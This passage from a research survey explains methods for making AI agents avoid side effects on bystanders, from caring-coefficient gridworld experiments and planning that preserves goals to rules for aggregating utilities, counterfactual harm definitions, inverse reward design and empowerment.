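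The salt example is a milder case of the same problem. The next student cannot finish unless the salt shaker is back on the shelves. Both careful robots take one step to put it back, but the one that judges reach by its own height may choose the top shelf, and then the shorter student needs an extra step to get it. That robot could have used a lower shelf without taking any extra steps itself.

In the cookies scenario there is no harm to prevent. The robot turns on an oven it did not use, so that the student who comes in to bake saves two steps. This is considerate if a student does come in to bake, but if nobody comes, the robot has left an oven on in an empty kitchen.

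The comparison in the table looks more like a fair test than it is, because the researchers designed the four scenarios to illustrate the method and told the robot which student was coming. A robot whose list contained only students without allergies would have cleaned the kitchen, left, and shut out the allergic student, just as the other robot did. But the robot doesn't need to be certain that the student has an allergy. If being unable to cook counts as a loss of 100 points, the extra step is worth taking whenever the chance of an allergy is above 1%.

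### How much should the agent care?

Craft-World is a larger gridworld based loosely on the game Minecraft. An agent that wants to make a box must collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory. The factory requires a key, and agents can store the only key in either of two places. In the two-stage version, a caring agent makes its box and leaves, then another agent enters to make one.

When the weight α₂ is 0, the caring agent leaves with the key, and the other agent cannot make anything. If α₂ is above 0, the caring agent returns the key on its way to the exit, which lowers its own reward little or not at all. At higher values, it also carries extra materials to the factory, losing 12 points for leaving extra wood there, and leaves the key near the door where the other agent will enter. The other agent gains less from this extra help than the caring agent loses, so their average reward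 falls. In the researchers' experiment, the total reward was highest at a middle value of α₂.

The 2021 preprint also lets both agents act at the same time. There is then no moment at which the caring agent hands over the world, so at every step it receives a share of the reward that it believes the others have just earned:

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

Here rᵢⱼ is the j-th possible reward function for agent i. The caring agent now needs a distribution over reward functions instead of value functions. The other agent follows a fixed routine. If the key is there, it picks up the key, then the hammer and the wood. If the key is missing, it waits for the key at one of the storage places. Alamdari and colleagues found three patterns of behaviour.

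| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the caring agent does | Its reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key before leaving | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. The caring agent loses 8 points by going second and saves the other agent 8, so going second is worthwhile only if α₂ exceeds 1.

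A very small weight is therefore enough to prevent the serious harm here, and above that the exact weight hardly affects the pair's combined outcome. This is encouraging because nobody knows the right weight. But it holds only because the harm to the bystander is so much larger than the agent's loss from preventing it. If returning the key had lost the agent 30 points and saved the bystander 40, the agent would have kept it at any weight below 0.75.

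Designers can also give each person a separate coefficient. In another gridworld, the shortest path to the exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points if someone walks through it. If the owner's coefficient is 0, the agent crosses the garden. At 1 it walks round, and at 10 it builds a fence, which costs it 50 points. The fence keeps out a third person who will come through later, which is worth 200 points to the agent at a coefficient of 10 but only 20 at a coefficient of 1. That person then has to take the long way round, so the agent has restricted one bystander to protect another. Whether it should do so depends on the coefficients the designer chose.

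### Keeping other people's skills usable

An agent may have a fair idea of what people can do without knowing how much they gain from doing it. For this case, Alamdari and colleagues replace value functions with options. In reinforcement learning, an option is a ready-made skill, such as collecting a package. It consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and an initiation set, which contains all the states from which someone can start using the skill. The final reward becomes

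α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(I) · [1 if s′ is in I, otherwise 0]

where P(I) is the probability that the next person will try the skill with initiation set I. If all the skills are equally likely, the agent is rewarded in proportion to how many of them people can still start.

They illustrate this with a mail room. The agent takes a key, collects a package and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five others, A to E, may want to collect packages later, and the agent considers them equally likely to come next. Only C and D can enter Room 1, where leaving the key takes the fewest steps. Everyone except E can enter Room 2. All five can enter the Common Area, but it is the furthest away.

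| Weight α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | Others who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | Common Area | 100% |

The weight α₂ determines how many extra steps the agent will take to help bystanders. Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 makes it usable by another 40% of the group, which is worth 0.4 × α₂, or less than half a step at a weight of 1 and two steps at a weight of 5. Moving it on to the Common Area helps only E and is worth 0.2 × α₂, or one step at a weight of 5 and five steps at a weight of 25. At a weight of 5, the agent therefore leaves the key in Room 2, even though it predicts that E will be locked out, because the walk to the Common Area takes more steps than helping one person in five is worth. An agent that averages over people will often do this to someone with unusual needs, even when its information is perfect.

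The same method can be used against people. A designer could give a negative weight to skills whose results the agent's user dislikes. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of an agent that could build a fence to stop a deer from eating the vegetables in a garden. They also acknowledge that someone could set the caring coefficients so that the agent deliberately makes other people worse off.

### Planning with other people's goals

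All these agents learned by trial and error. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to symbolic planning. A symbolic planner describes the world as a list of facts that are true or false, and knows in advance which facts each action adds or deletes. It can therefore work out exactly which goals a plan would prevent someone from achieving.

In their example, a robot truck has to drive to a factory. It leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or a pile of wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the animals cannot reach any of the three. But the truck can clean as many as three squares, and if it chooses them well, only the wood remains out of reach.

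The planner scores a plan by adding up the goals it blocks:

score = Σ w(g, i) · [1 if agent i can no longer reach goal g, otherwise 0]

The sum covers only goals that were reachable at the start. If each weight w is the probability that agent i comes next and has goal g, the plan with the lowest score is the most likely to leave the next agent's goal reachable.

To find that plan, Klassen and colleagues turn the problem into one larger planning problem. The planner first gets the truck to the factory and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then plans for an animal to reach its goal from there, restores the copy, and does the same for the next goal. It can skip a goal, but this adds the goal's weight to the plan's total penalty. The complete plan with the lowest penalty therefore begins with a truck route that blocks as little as possible.

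Sometimes a bystander can still reach a goal, but not in the way they intended. In the truck's improved plan, the raccoon can get to the fountain, but oil still covers part of the route it was going to take. Klassen and colleagues score this kind of harm separately, since having to make a new plan also burdens the bystander. A third score counts the facts that changed even though the task didn't require it.

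Across twelve problems, ordinary planning blocked ten goals in total, and planning to preserve goals blocked one. The improvement came from only five problems, three of which were the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. In the other seven, ordinary planning already blocked no goals.

An agent that changes fewer facts about the world can evidently do more harm to the person who comes next. In the truck problem, minimising changes reduced the number of changed facts from 17 to 13 but still left all three animal goals out of reach. In a floor-tiling problem, it reduced the number from six to two but blocked a goal that ordinary planning had left achievable.

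Goal-preserving planning took between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, not counting the time needed to set up the larger problem, while ordinary planning took about half a second. The method considers only what each agent can do immediately afterwards, not a series of goals over a longer period. It also protects only listed goals, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot working to preserve them might disrupt the environment further and block goals that nobody had listed.

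### Leaving people with false beliefs

If the robot moves the plates to another cupboard in the kitchen, the next student may look in the old one first, and so be worse off even though nothing is broken or out of reach. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title term for changes to what others know or believe that the agent's objective did not specify. The agent can create a false belief, leave someone ignorant of something they used to know, or give someone a true belief that leads them to a bad decision. In their example of the last kind, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open. Bob wrongly believes that an open mall would be safe, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

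In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a short talk on the same work, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but nobody can inspect another person's beliefs.

The original reward does not cover these cases, because V(s′) depends only on the state of the world. Someone who cannot see inside the cupboards acts on what they have observed so far. Klassen and colleagues therefore use V(h, s′), the value of state s′ for a person with history of observations h, and change the final reward to

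α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s′)]

The expectation is again over the possible value functions. If the robot moves the plates while the student is out, h stays the same but s′ changes, so the student walks to the wrong cupboard and the value drops.

Five small kitchen experiments compare this robot with one that has only its task reward and another that assumes people can see everything. The table shows the human's loss with each robot.

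| Experiment | Considers what the human sees | Task reward only | Assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human wants the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| B: human wants the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: as A, but human checks only one cupboard | 0 | cannot finish | 0 |
| D: wet floor with a warning sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| E: expired food in a cupboard | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In A and B, the robot considers it equally likely that the human wants the dishes or the utensils. The considerate robot puts everything back where it found it and loses four points by doing so. The robot that follows only its task reward leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quicker. The third robot moves everything to the right-hand cupboard, which would be more convenient for someone who already knew it was there.

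The good result depends on the weight, which was 4.01. If the robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard, the human loses seven points if they want the dishes and none if they want the utensils, an average loss of 3.5. At a weight of 1, the robot would not have given up four points to avoid that loss.

In D, a robot that takes the direct path knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the human slips. A robot that assumes the human can see the water has no reason to protect the sign. In E, the danger comes from the human's true belief that the cupboard contains food. If the robot leaves the cupboard open, the human sees the food, can't tell that it has expired, eats it and gets sick. The considerate robot takes one extra step to close the door.

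Experiment C is one of the few in this line of work in which the robot's model of the human is wrong. The robot expects a person who fails to find the dishes to try the other cupboard, but this person gives up. The error does no harm because the robot has already put the dishes back where the person looks first. This was partly luck, because if the robot had been wrong about which cupboard the person would try first, the same behaviour could have left them without dishes.

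The method penalises false beliefs only if they reduce the human's expected reward, so a robot could mislead someone without penalty as long as that reward didn't fall. Some people would regard being misled as a harm in its own right.

### Where would the value functions come from?

Most of these experiments gave the agent the correct value function. Alamdari and colleagues write that, for ease of explanation, they treat the agent as certain of this function, except in one case where it considers a small number of possible functions. According to the preprint, they first trained the other agents in the same gridworld for between 300,000 and 900,000 steps, then gave the resulting value functions to the caring agent. In the experiments on beliefs, the researchers wrote the human policies by hand. Researchers can't do either with real students, so the results show how an agent behaves once it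 has the right information about bystanders, but show very little about whether it could get that information.

In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues say they did not address how to get a realistic distribution, though they mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. They add that if the distribution is wrong, people may believe a policy protects others when it doesn't.

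The workshop paper *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, suggests a more specific method. The robot could draw possible human reward functions at random, learn a good policy for each in simulation, and calculate the value functions from those policies. The robot needs to know what the human can observe, and the two must have equivalent actions available. The second assumption fails when a tall robot can reach a top shelf that the human can't. Someone would also still have to supply the distribution over reward functions. The 2023 version of the paper calls the source of P(V) an important challenge and suggests inferring it from people's behaviour.

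The group's 2024 paper applies the method to pluralistic alignment, the problem of making AI systems fit people whose values differ. Alamdari and colleagues argue that, to be well aligned in this sense, an agent should pursue its goals in ways that add to the group's welfare and leave others able to pursue theirs. It need not adopt their preferences or follow their social norms. They let a caring coefficient apply to a subgroup as well as to an individual, and suggest that voting could combine the value functions of the subgroup's members. The paper has no new experiments and still takes P(V) as given.

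In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a supplied distribution. Their test is based on an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In their gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal square, but vats stand in the way, and some have a person trapped inside. The task reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly.

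The agent makes up several tasks with random rewards and learns from its own experience to estimate how well it could do at each task from different states. It uses these estimates to penalise side effects, much as AUP does. It also judges the other person's situation by working out what the estimates would be if it were in that person's place, and an additional reward encourages it to improve that situation.

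On one map, the vat with the person inside stood on the shortest path. An agent with only the task reward rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes because smashing the vat was quicker than walking round it. When Tong and colleagues added only the side-effect penalty, the agent learned to leave the vat intact with the person still inside, and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. With both additions, the rate was 99.8%, and it was the same when the vat stood to one side, where the agent with only the task reward rescued nobody. On a map with an empty vat in the way, the agent with both additions left 99.2% of vats whole, compared with 3.8% for the agent with only the task reward.

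These figures are strong evidence that penalising side effects can make things worse for a bystander who needs the agent to change something. They are weaker evidence about estimating what unfamiliar people need. The trapped person never moves, and the researchers deliberately built the environment so that the agent could fall into a vat and stay there until the episode ended. The agent had therefore experienced the harm of being trapped. The robot in the peanut scenario has no experience of an allergy, so if it put itself in the student's place, it would still conclude that a wiped counter was clean enough.

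## How should many possible utilities become one measure of harm?

An agent can take only one action at a time, so even if it has a perfect list of bystanders' value functions, it has to turn the list into a single number. The weighted sum from the kitchen experiments is one of three formulas that Alamdari and colleagues give for this number. V, P(V) and s′ mean the same as before, and s₀ is the starting state.

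expected value: Σ P(V) · V(s′)

worst case: the smallest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0

truncated sum: Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The expected value rewards the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. The worst case rewards it only for improving the worst possibility on the list, however unlikely it is. The truncated sum gives no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start, so changes from that starting point can lower the agent's reward but not raise it.

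### One doll, three places to leave it

Alamdari and colleagues compared the formulas in a gridworld with a single doll. Six agents enter one after another, each through its own entrance. Each agent's goal is to play with the doll and then leave the way it came, and it loses one point per step. The first agent is the considerate one. It gives the others' prospects a weight of 10 and treats the possible value functions as equally likely.

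If the first agent uses the expected value, it leaves the doll as close as it can to most of the entrances. If it uses the worst case, it chooses the best spot for the agent who has the furthest to walk. If it uses the truncated sum, it returns the doll to its original spot, because moving it anywhere else would make things worse for agent 6. An agent that imagines itself as the next player leaves the doll at its own door, and an agent that considers only its task reward takes the doll away.

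In a simpler version, A, B and C enter a corridor at position 0, D enters at position 10, and the doll starts at position 8. Each loses one point for every step they take to reach the doll, and all four are equally likely to come next.

| Doll left at | A, B and C (each) | D | Expected value | Worst case | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | −2.5 | −10 | −8.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −7.25 |
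| 8 | −8 | −2 | −6.5 | −8 | −6.5 |

The highest number in each of the last three columns is in a different row. If the agent moves the doll to 0, A, B and C each save eight steps and D needs eight more. This move raises the expected value because the total gain is three times D's loss. The truncated sum includes only D's loss.

But the truncated sum protects D only if D has a separate value function. In their preprint, Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent using this sum might still cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. Suppose the designer had put all four people into one value function, which the method allows. Their combined value is −26 at the start and −10 with the doll at position 0, so the formula gives a loss of zero, even though D now has to walk the whole corridor.

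### One uncertain person or several different people

The same table could describe a single person who will enter at position 0 with 75% probability and at position 10 with 25% probability. Leaving the doll at 0 is then a sensible bet on that person's behalf, since the same person who risks having to walk will probably not have to. With four people, the expected value is the same, but D does all the walking and gets nothing in return.

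More information would also help the agent with the single person, because it could learn which way that person will come in and put the doll there. It wouldn't help with A, B, C and D, who would still want the doll in different places even if the agent knew everything about them.

The worst-case formula doesn't separate these situations either. The preprint therefore includes another rule, based on the worst-off person:

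the smallest value, over all people i, of αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about person i's value function, and αᵢ is that person's caring coefficient. The agent first averages over its guesses about each person, then finds the person with the lowest result. Alamdari and colleagues took the idea from the maximin or "Rawlsian" measure of social welfare, which equals the welfare of a society's worst-off member.

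With four people in the corridor and equal coefficients, this rule puts the doll at position 5, as the worst-case rule does. With only one person, whose entry point is uncertain, it puts the doll at 0 because it averages over where they might enter. The worst-case rule still puts it at 5.

The rules differ more when there is a small chance of a large loss. Suppose one student has a 1% chance of having an allergy that would make them lose 100 points, and another will certainly lose three points. The worst-case rule makes the agent deal with the allergy. The agent helps the second student under the worst-off-person rule, because the first student's expected loss is only one point.

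Both rules can give odd results. If the list includes someone whose value is −1,000 whatever the agent does, the worst case is always −1,000, so the agent has no reason to spare anyone else a smaller loss. The coefficients in the worst-off-person rule also have the opposite effect when values are positive. A larger αᵢ lowers a negative value, so the agent pays more attention to that person, but it raises a positive one, so the agent pays less.

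### Utilities on different scales

The corridor example works because everyone loses one point per step. In general, a utility function only represents a person's preferences, including their preferences between gambles. If we multiply the function by a positive number or add a constant, those preferences stay the same, so U and 10U + 3 describe the same person equally well.

The choice between them can still change what the agent does. If D's value function happens to count ten points per step, the expected value puts the doll at D's end of the corridor. Adding a constant doesn't affect which option the expected value or the truncated sum favors, because it changes every option equally, but it can affect which option the worst-case rule favors. If D's function also includes the six steps D takes to get to the corridor, all of D's values fall by six and the worst-case rule leaves the doll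 at 8 instead of 5, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Alamdari and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. They suggest that designers might use the caring coefficients to put everyone on a common scale, but add that the right values may be hard to find. The garden experiment shows why. The agent built a fence because the owner's loss of 20 points was multiplied by a coefficient of 10. It would have built the same fence if the designer had recorded the loss as 200 points and kept the coefficient at 1, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether the owner was badly harmed or the designer gave the owner extra weight.

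### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It starts by assuming that each person's preferences between gambles meet the standard conditions for rational choice (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms), so that each person i prefers gambles with a higher expected value of some utility function Uᵢ. It assumes that the ranking for the group as a whole meets the same conditions. The last assumption is that if every member is indifferent between two gambles, the group ranking is too. Then the group ranking must follow the expected value of

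W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

apart from a constant that makes no difference. The reasoning is fairly short. By the last assumption, the group's utility can depend only on the list of members' expected utilities. If we toss a coin to choose between two gambles, everyone's expected utility is halfway between its two previous values, and so is the group's. The same holds for any other odds, and only a weighted sum behaves like this for all of them. If the group must also prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights can all be positive.

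The theorem supports the expected value over the other formulas, but it doesn't supply the weights. If we double U₁ and halve w₁, W stays the same. A designer who accepts the theorem therefore knows to add the utilities, but not how many of one student's points equal one of another's. We also need a further assumption to treat the Uᵢ as measures of how well people's lives are going, because they only describe how people choose between gambles.

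One can also reject the assumption that a group should rank gambles as a rational individual does. Suppose two students want the one free slot in the oven. Giving it to either student yields utilities of 1 and 0, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 0.5. With equal weights, W is the same in all three cases. The worst-off-person rule ranks the coin toss higher, which violates the axiom that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either one. Someone who thinks the coin toss is fairer will probably conclude that the axiom is flawed when applied to groups.

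### Normalising the scales

A designer could try to get the weights from the utilities themselves. Range normalisation rescales each person's utility so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1:

(U − lowest U) / (highest U − lowest U)

Suppose the robot can leave the kitchen fan on or off. One student finds the noise slightly annoying, and another has asthma and badly needs the fan. Each student's best option is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0, so their preferences cancel out exactly and the robot has no reason to leave the fan on.

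Now suppose the designer adds a third option, throwing out all the food. For the first student this is 20 times as bad as the noise, so the noise now counts as only 0.05. The second student would still rather lose the food than the fan, so losing the fan still counts as 1. The robot leaves the fan on, which seems right, but it does so only because of an option it was never going to choose. Adding an option that the second student dreaded much more than losing the fan could have had the opposite effect.

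Variance normalisation subtracts each person's average utility over the listed options and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much their utilities vary:

(U − mean of U) / standard deviation of U

Measuring each person's utility in standard deviations gives more weight to rare needs. Suppose an allergic student is equally happy with 99 of the 100 ways the robot could leave the kitchen, but can't use the kitchen at all if the robot leaves it the other way. The gap between the student's good and bad options is about ten standard deviations. For a student who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half equally, the gap is two. This gives unusual bystanders some protection, but how much depends on how finely the designer divides up the options. If the list has only four options and one is bad for the allergic student, the gap shrinks to 2.3.

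Both methods assume that everyone has about the same amount at stake. A student who barely cares what happens in the kitchen therefore gets almost as much influence as one who could end up in hospital. Neither method can assign a scale to someone who is completely indifferent, because that would require dividing by zero.

### Harm and what would have happened anyway

The three rules judge the state the agent leaves behind, but how a loss came about may also matter. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rate is 80% either way, yet doctors tend to favour Treatment 1 because it kills nobody.

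To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare each outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, which serves as the baseline. If utility depends only on the outcome, the harm done by action a that led to outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given that action a led to y. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the chance that the patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. This is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2, since half of the 20% of patients that Treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own.

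Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the overall gain in expected utility. Both treatments gain 0.3 over doing nothing. For Treatment 1 that is 0.3 − 0, and for Treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, so Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty:

U(y) − λ · h(a, y)

With any λ above 0, the agent prefers Treatment 1.

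Like this penalty, the truncated sum counts losses and ignores gains. But it is calculated from V, which is already an average over everything that might happen next. Treatment 2 raises a patient's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8, so the truncated sum includes no loss, even though the treatment kills some patients. Finding the harm requires working out which patients it kills and whether they would have lived without it. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so the calculation needs a causal model of how actions produce outcomes. Richens and colleagues assume that this model is known, but say that one can still calculate an upper limit on the harm without it.

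The method was applied to the drug aripiprazole, using a model fitted to clinical trial data. The dose with the greatest expected effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. In the model, a somewhat lower dose could reduce the expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80, and her assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds a certain $10. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and cancels the investment if it is risk-averse enough, because it treats ordinary market swings as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm either makes the trade or increases the investment,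 and never lowers Alice's expected return.

Richens and colleagues also prove a more worrying result about objectives that score only actions and outcomes, including those learned from human feedback. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that an agent maximising the objective will do needless harm, even if it retrains. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely, but it does mean that an agent that has learned to avoid harm in one kitchen may not avoid it in another.

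### The dispute over the default

The harm this formula gives depends heavily on which action is the default. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, point out that an agent that takes the default action never counts as doing harm. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the doctor has clearly harmed the patient. But if the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives a harm of zero. Similarly, a delivery robot that blocks a doorway counts as harming nobody if delivery robots normally block doorways.

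Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, meaning a level of wellbeing that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below this level and caused that outcome rather than a better one. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), they measure the harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

where d is the default utility, u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) is the utility of the better one. If several better outcomes were possible, they take the largest result.

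Measuring harm against a default helps to separate harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so Batman did him no harm. If Robin were his caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would harm him. Similarly, a robot that doesn't preheat the oven for the next student harms that student only if people have come to rely on the robot to do so.

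The two approaches also differ over what counts as a cause. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone there. Under a plain comparison with what would have happened otherwise, the bomb does no harm, since the refugees would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that allows one to hold some facts fixed, such as that the rebels killed nobody, and then ask whether the refugees would have lived without the bomb. Richens and colleagues have a more general formula that can handle such cases, but Beckers and colleagues object that it lets the modeller choose which causal paths to count.

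For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues consider every available alternative and take being cured as the default. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, assuming the treatments' effects are independent. Treatment 1 is still less harmful, but the difference is much smaller than before.

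They also object that if no treatment is the default, a hospital can avoid all harm by treating nobody, and would prefer this to Treatment 2. That is true of a hospital that only minimises harm. With the penalty that Richens and colleagues propose, no treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the hospital would leave patients untreated only if λ were above 3. The drug example used values of λ up to 100, so a value above 3 is not extreme.

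Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes finds harm where there is none and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is hard in general but expect most practical cases to be small or regular enough to make it feasible.

Comparisons with a changing default can also form a cycle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three options for patients with latent tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

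| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 stay latent (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get highly resistant TB (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get less resistant TB (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on none than on weak ones. A hospital that started with no antibiotics and switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no antibiotics. The average rank is 3.5 for every option, so comparing expected utilities would show no difference.

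This version of harm counts how many people are worse off but ignores how much worse off they are. The penalty in *Counterfactual harm* includes the size of the loss. With one fixed default, it also gives each action a single score, so the ranking of actions can't be circular. Circular rankings could return if a designer kept updating the default, for example by comparing each new robot policy with the previous one.

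All of these definitions require knowing what the harmed person values. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) describes a patient who cares about counterfactual harm and one who doesn't. Both start by specifying an ordinary utility function, and the first then modifies it. Unlike a patient, who can tell a doctor what matters to them, a bystander hasn't given the agent this information.

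### Who bears the harm

An agent that affects many people also has to combine the harms to them. Beckers and colleagues note that if we add the harms, we assume that one unit of harm to one person matters as much as one unit to another. Even if we accept that, the total leaves out how the harm is distributed. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected total as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of that harm, but people tend to find singling out a victim much worse.

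They suggest adding a penalty when the average harm within some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. The designer has to list the groups in advance, though a group can be just one person. In the corridor, such a penalty could protect D even under a rule that adds everyone's harm. If every available option harms some listed group, the agent goes back to comparing totals.

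Measuring harm against a default can also block some trades that a plain sum of utilities would allow. In a familiar example, the sum favours killing a healthy passer-by for his organs to save five hospital patients. If the default for everyone is to continue in their present state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by, and leaving him alone harms nobody, because the patients were already ill. A kitchen robot with this kind of default would not take one student's dinner to feed five others, but it would also have no reason to help the five if they arrived hungry.

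Small probabilities are also hard to handle. Beckers and colleagues observe that people treat the risk of a fatal crash on an everyday drive as zero, but give too much weight to an unfamiliar risk of the same size. Their approach lets a designer replace each probability with a weighted one that matches people's attitudes. This could endanger bystanders, because a designer could also use the weighting to treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of an allergy as zero.

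### Planning for the worst candidate reward

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that a designer writes down as evidence about the true one, and applies worst-case reasoning to what the designer meant. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through any lava it meets.

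Their robot reasons that Alice would have seen the same good behaviour in her tests whether her reward penalised lava, ignored it or favoured it. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain on a path. If φ(ξ) lists the features of path ξ and w lists the weights, the path's reward is w · φ(ξ). The probability that w is the true set of weights is proportional to

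P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before the robot sees Alice's reward, and φ̃ is the average feature list that her reward produces on the test maps. β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights that would make nearly any behaviour look good.

The robot draws a sample of candidate weights from this distribution and picks the path with the best worst case:

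choose ξ to maximise the smallest w · φ(ξ) in the sample

The robot can't simply average the candidate utilities, because it would then make the same choices as if it planned with one average utility, and its uncertainty about lava would have no effect. If it plans for the worst case instead, it goes around the lava, because at least one candidate always gives lava a very low utility.

In gridworlds where 5% of the squares were lava, robots using this method entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward. They did so even when they had no direct lava detector and saw only 50 numerical measurements per square. Results were worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

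Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the robot was more reliable when it used the worst candidate for each step rather than for the whole path. One sampled candidate that penalised lava was then enough to make the robot avoid it, whereas the whole-path version needed a single candidate that was right about every terrain. Added constants were a problem here too. If shifting the features gives one action a score of zero under every candidate, the robot picks that action unless another beats it under all of them. The researchers therefore had to choose a reference point, and the average features from the test maps worked best.

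The uncertainty here is only about what Alice intended, so there is no need to compare different people's utilities. Bystanders benefit if Alice would have wanted the robot to spare them and the robot can perceive whatever affects them. If she tested the robot in an empty kitchen, it would probably keep away from people.

A robot that follows the worst-case rule would also avoid anything else that was missing from the tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. It might also drive round an injured bystander lying in the corridor if the tests included nothing similar. They expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions in such cases, because the worst-case rule can't distinguish a danger from an opportunity.

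## Can power or freedom of choice stand in for unknown goals?

An agent could protect people's power to act instead of combining a list of possible utilities. A student who can still enter every room and use every appliance can probably do what they came to do, whether that is making a salad or a cup of tea. The agent then needs only a measure of how much the student can do. Researchers first used such measures in assistants that help one person. When they later added a second person, the assistant often left that person worse off.

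### Power in bits

The best-known measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the mutual information between a person's actions A and the later state S:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of S, −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), which measures in bits how uncertain we are about where the person will end up. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what they did.

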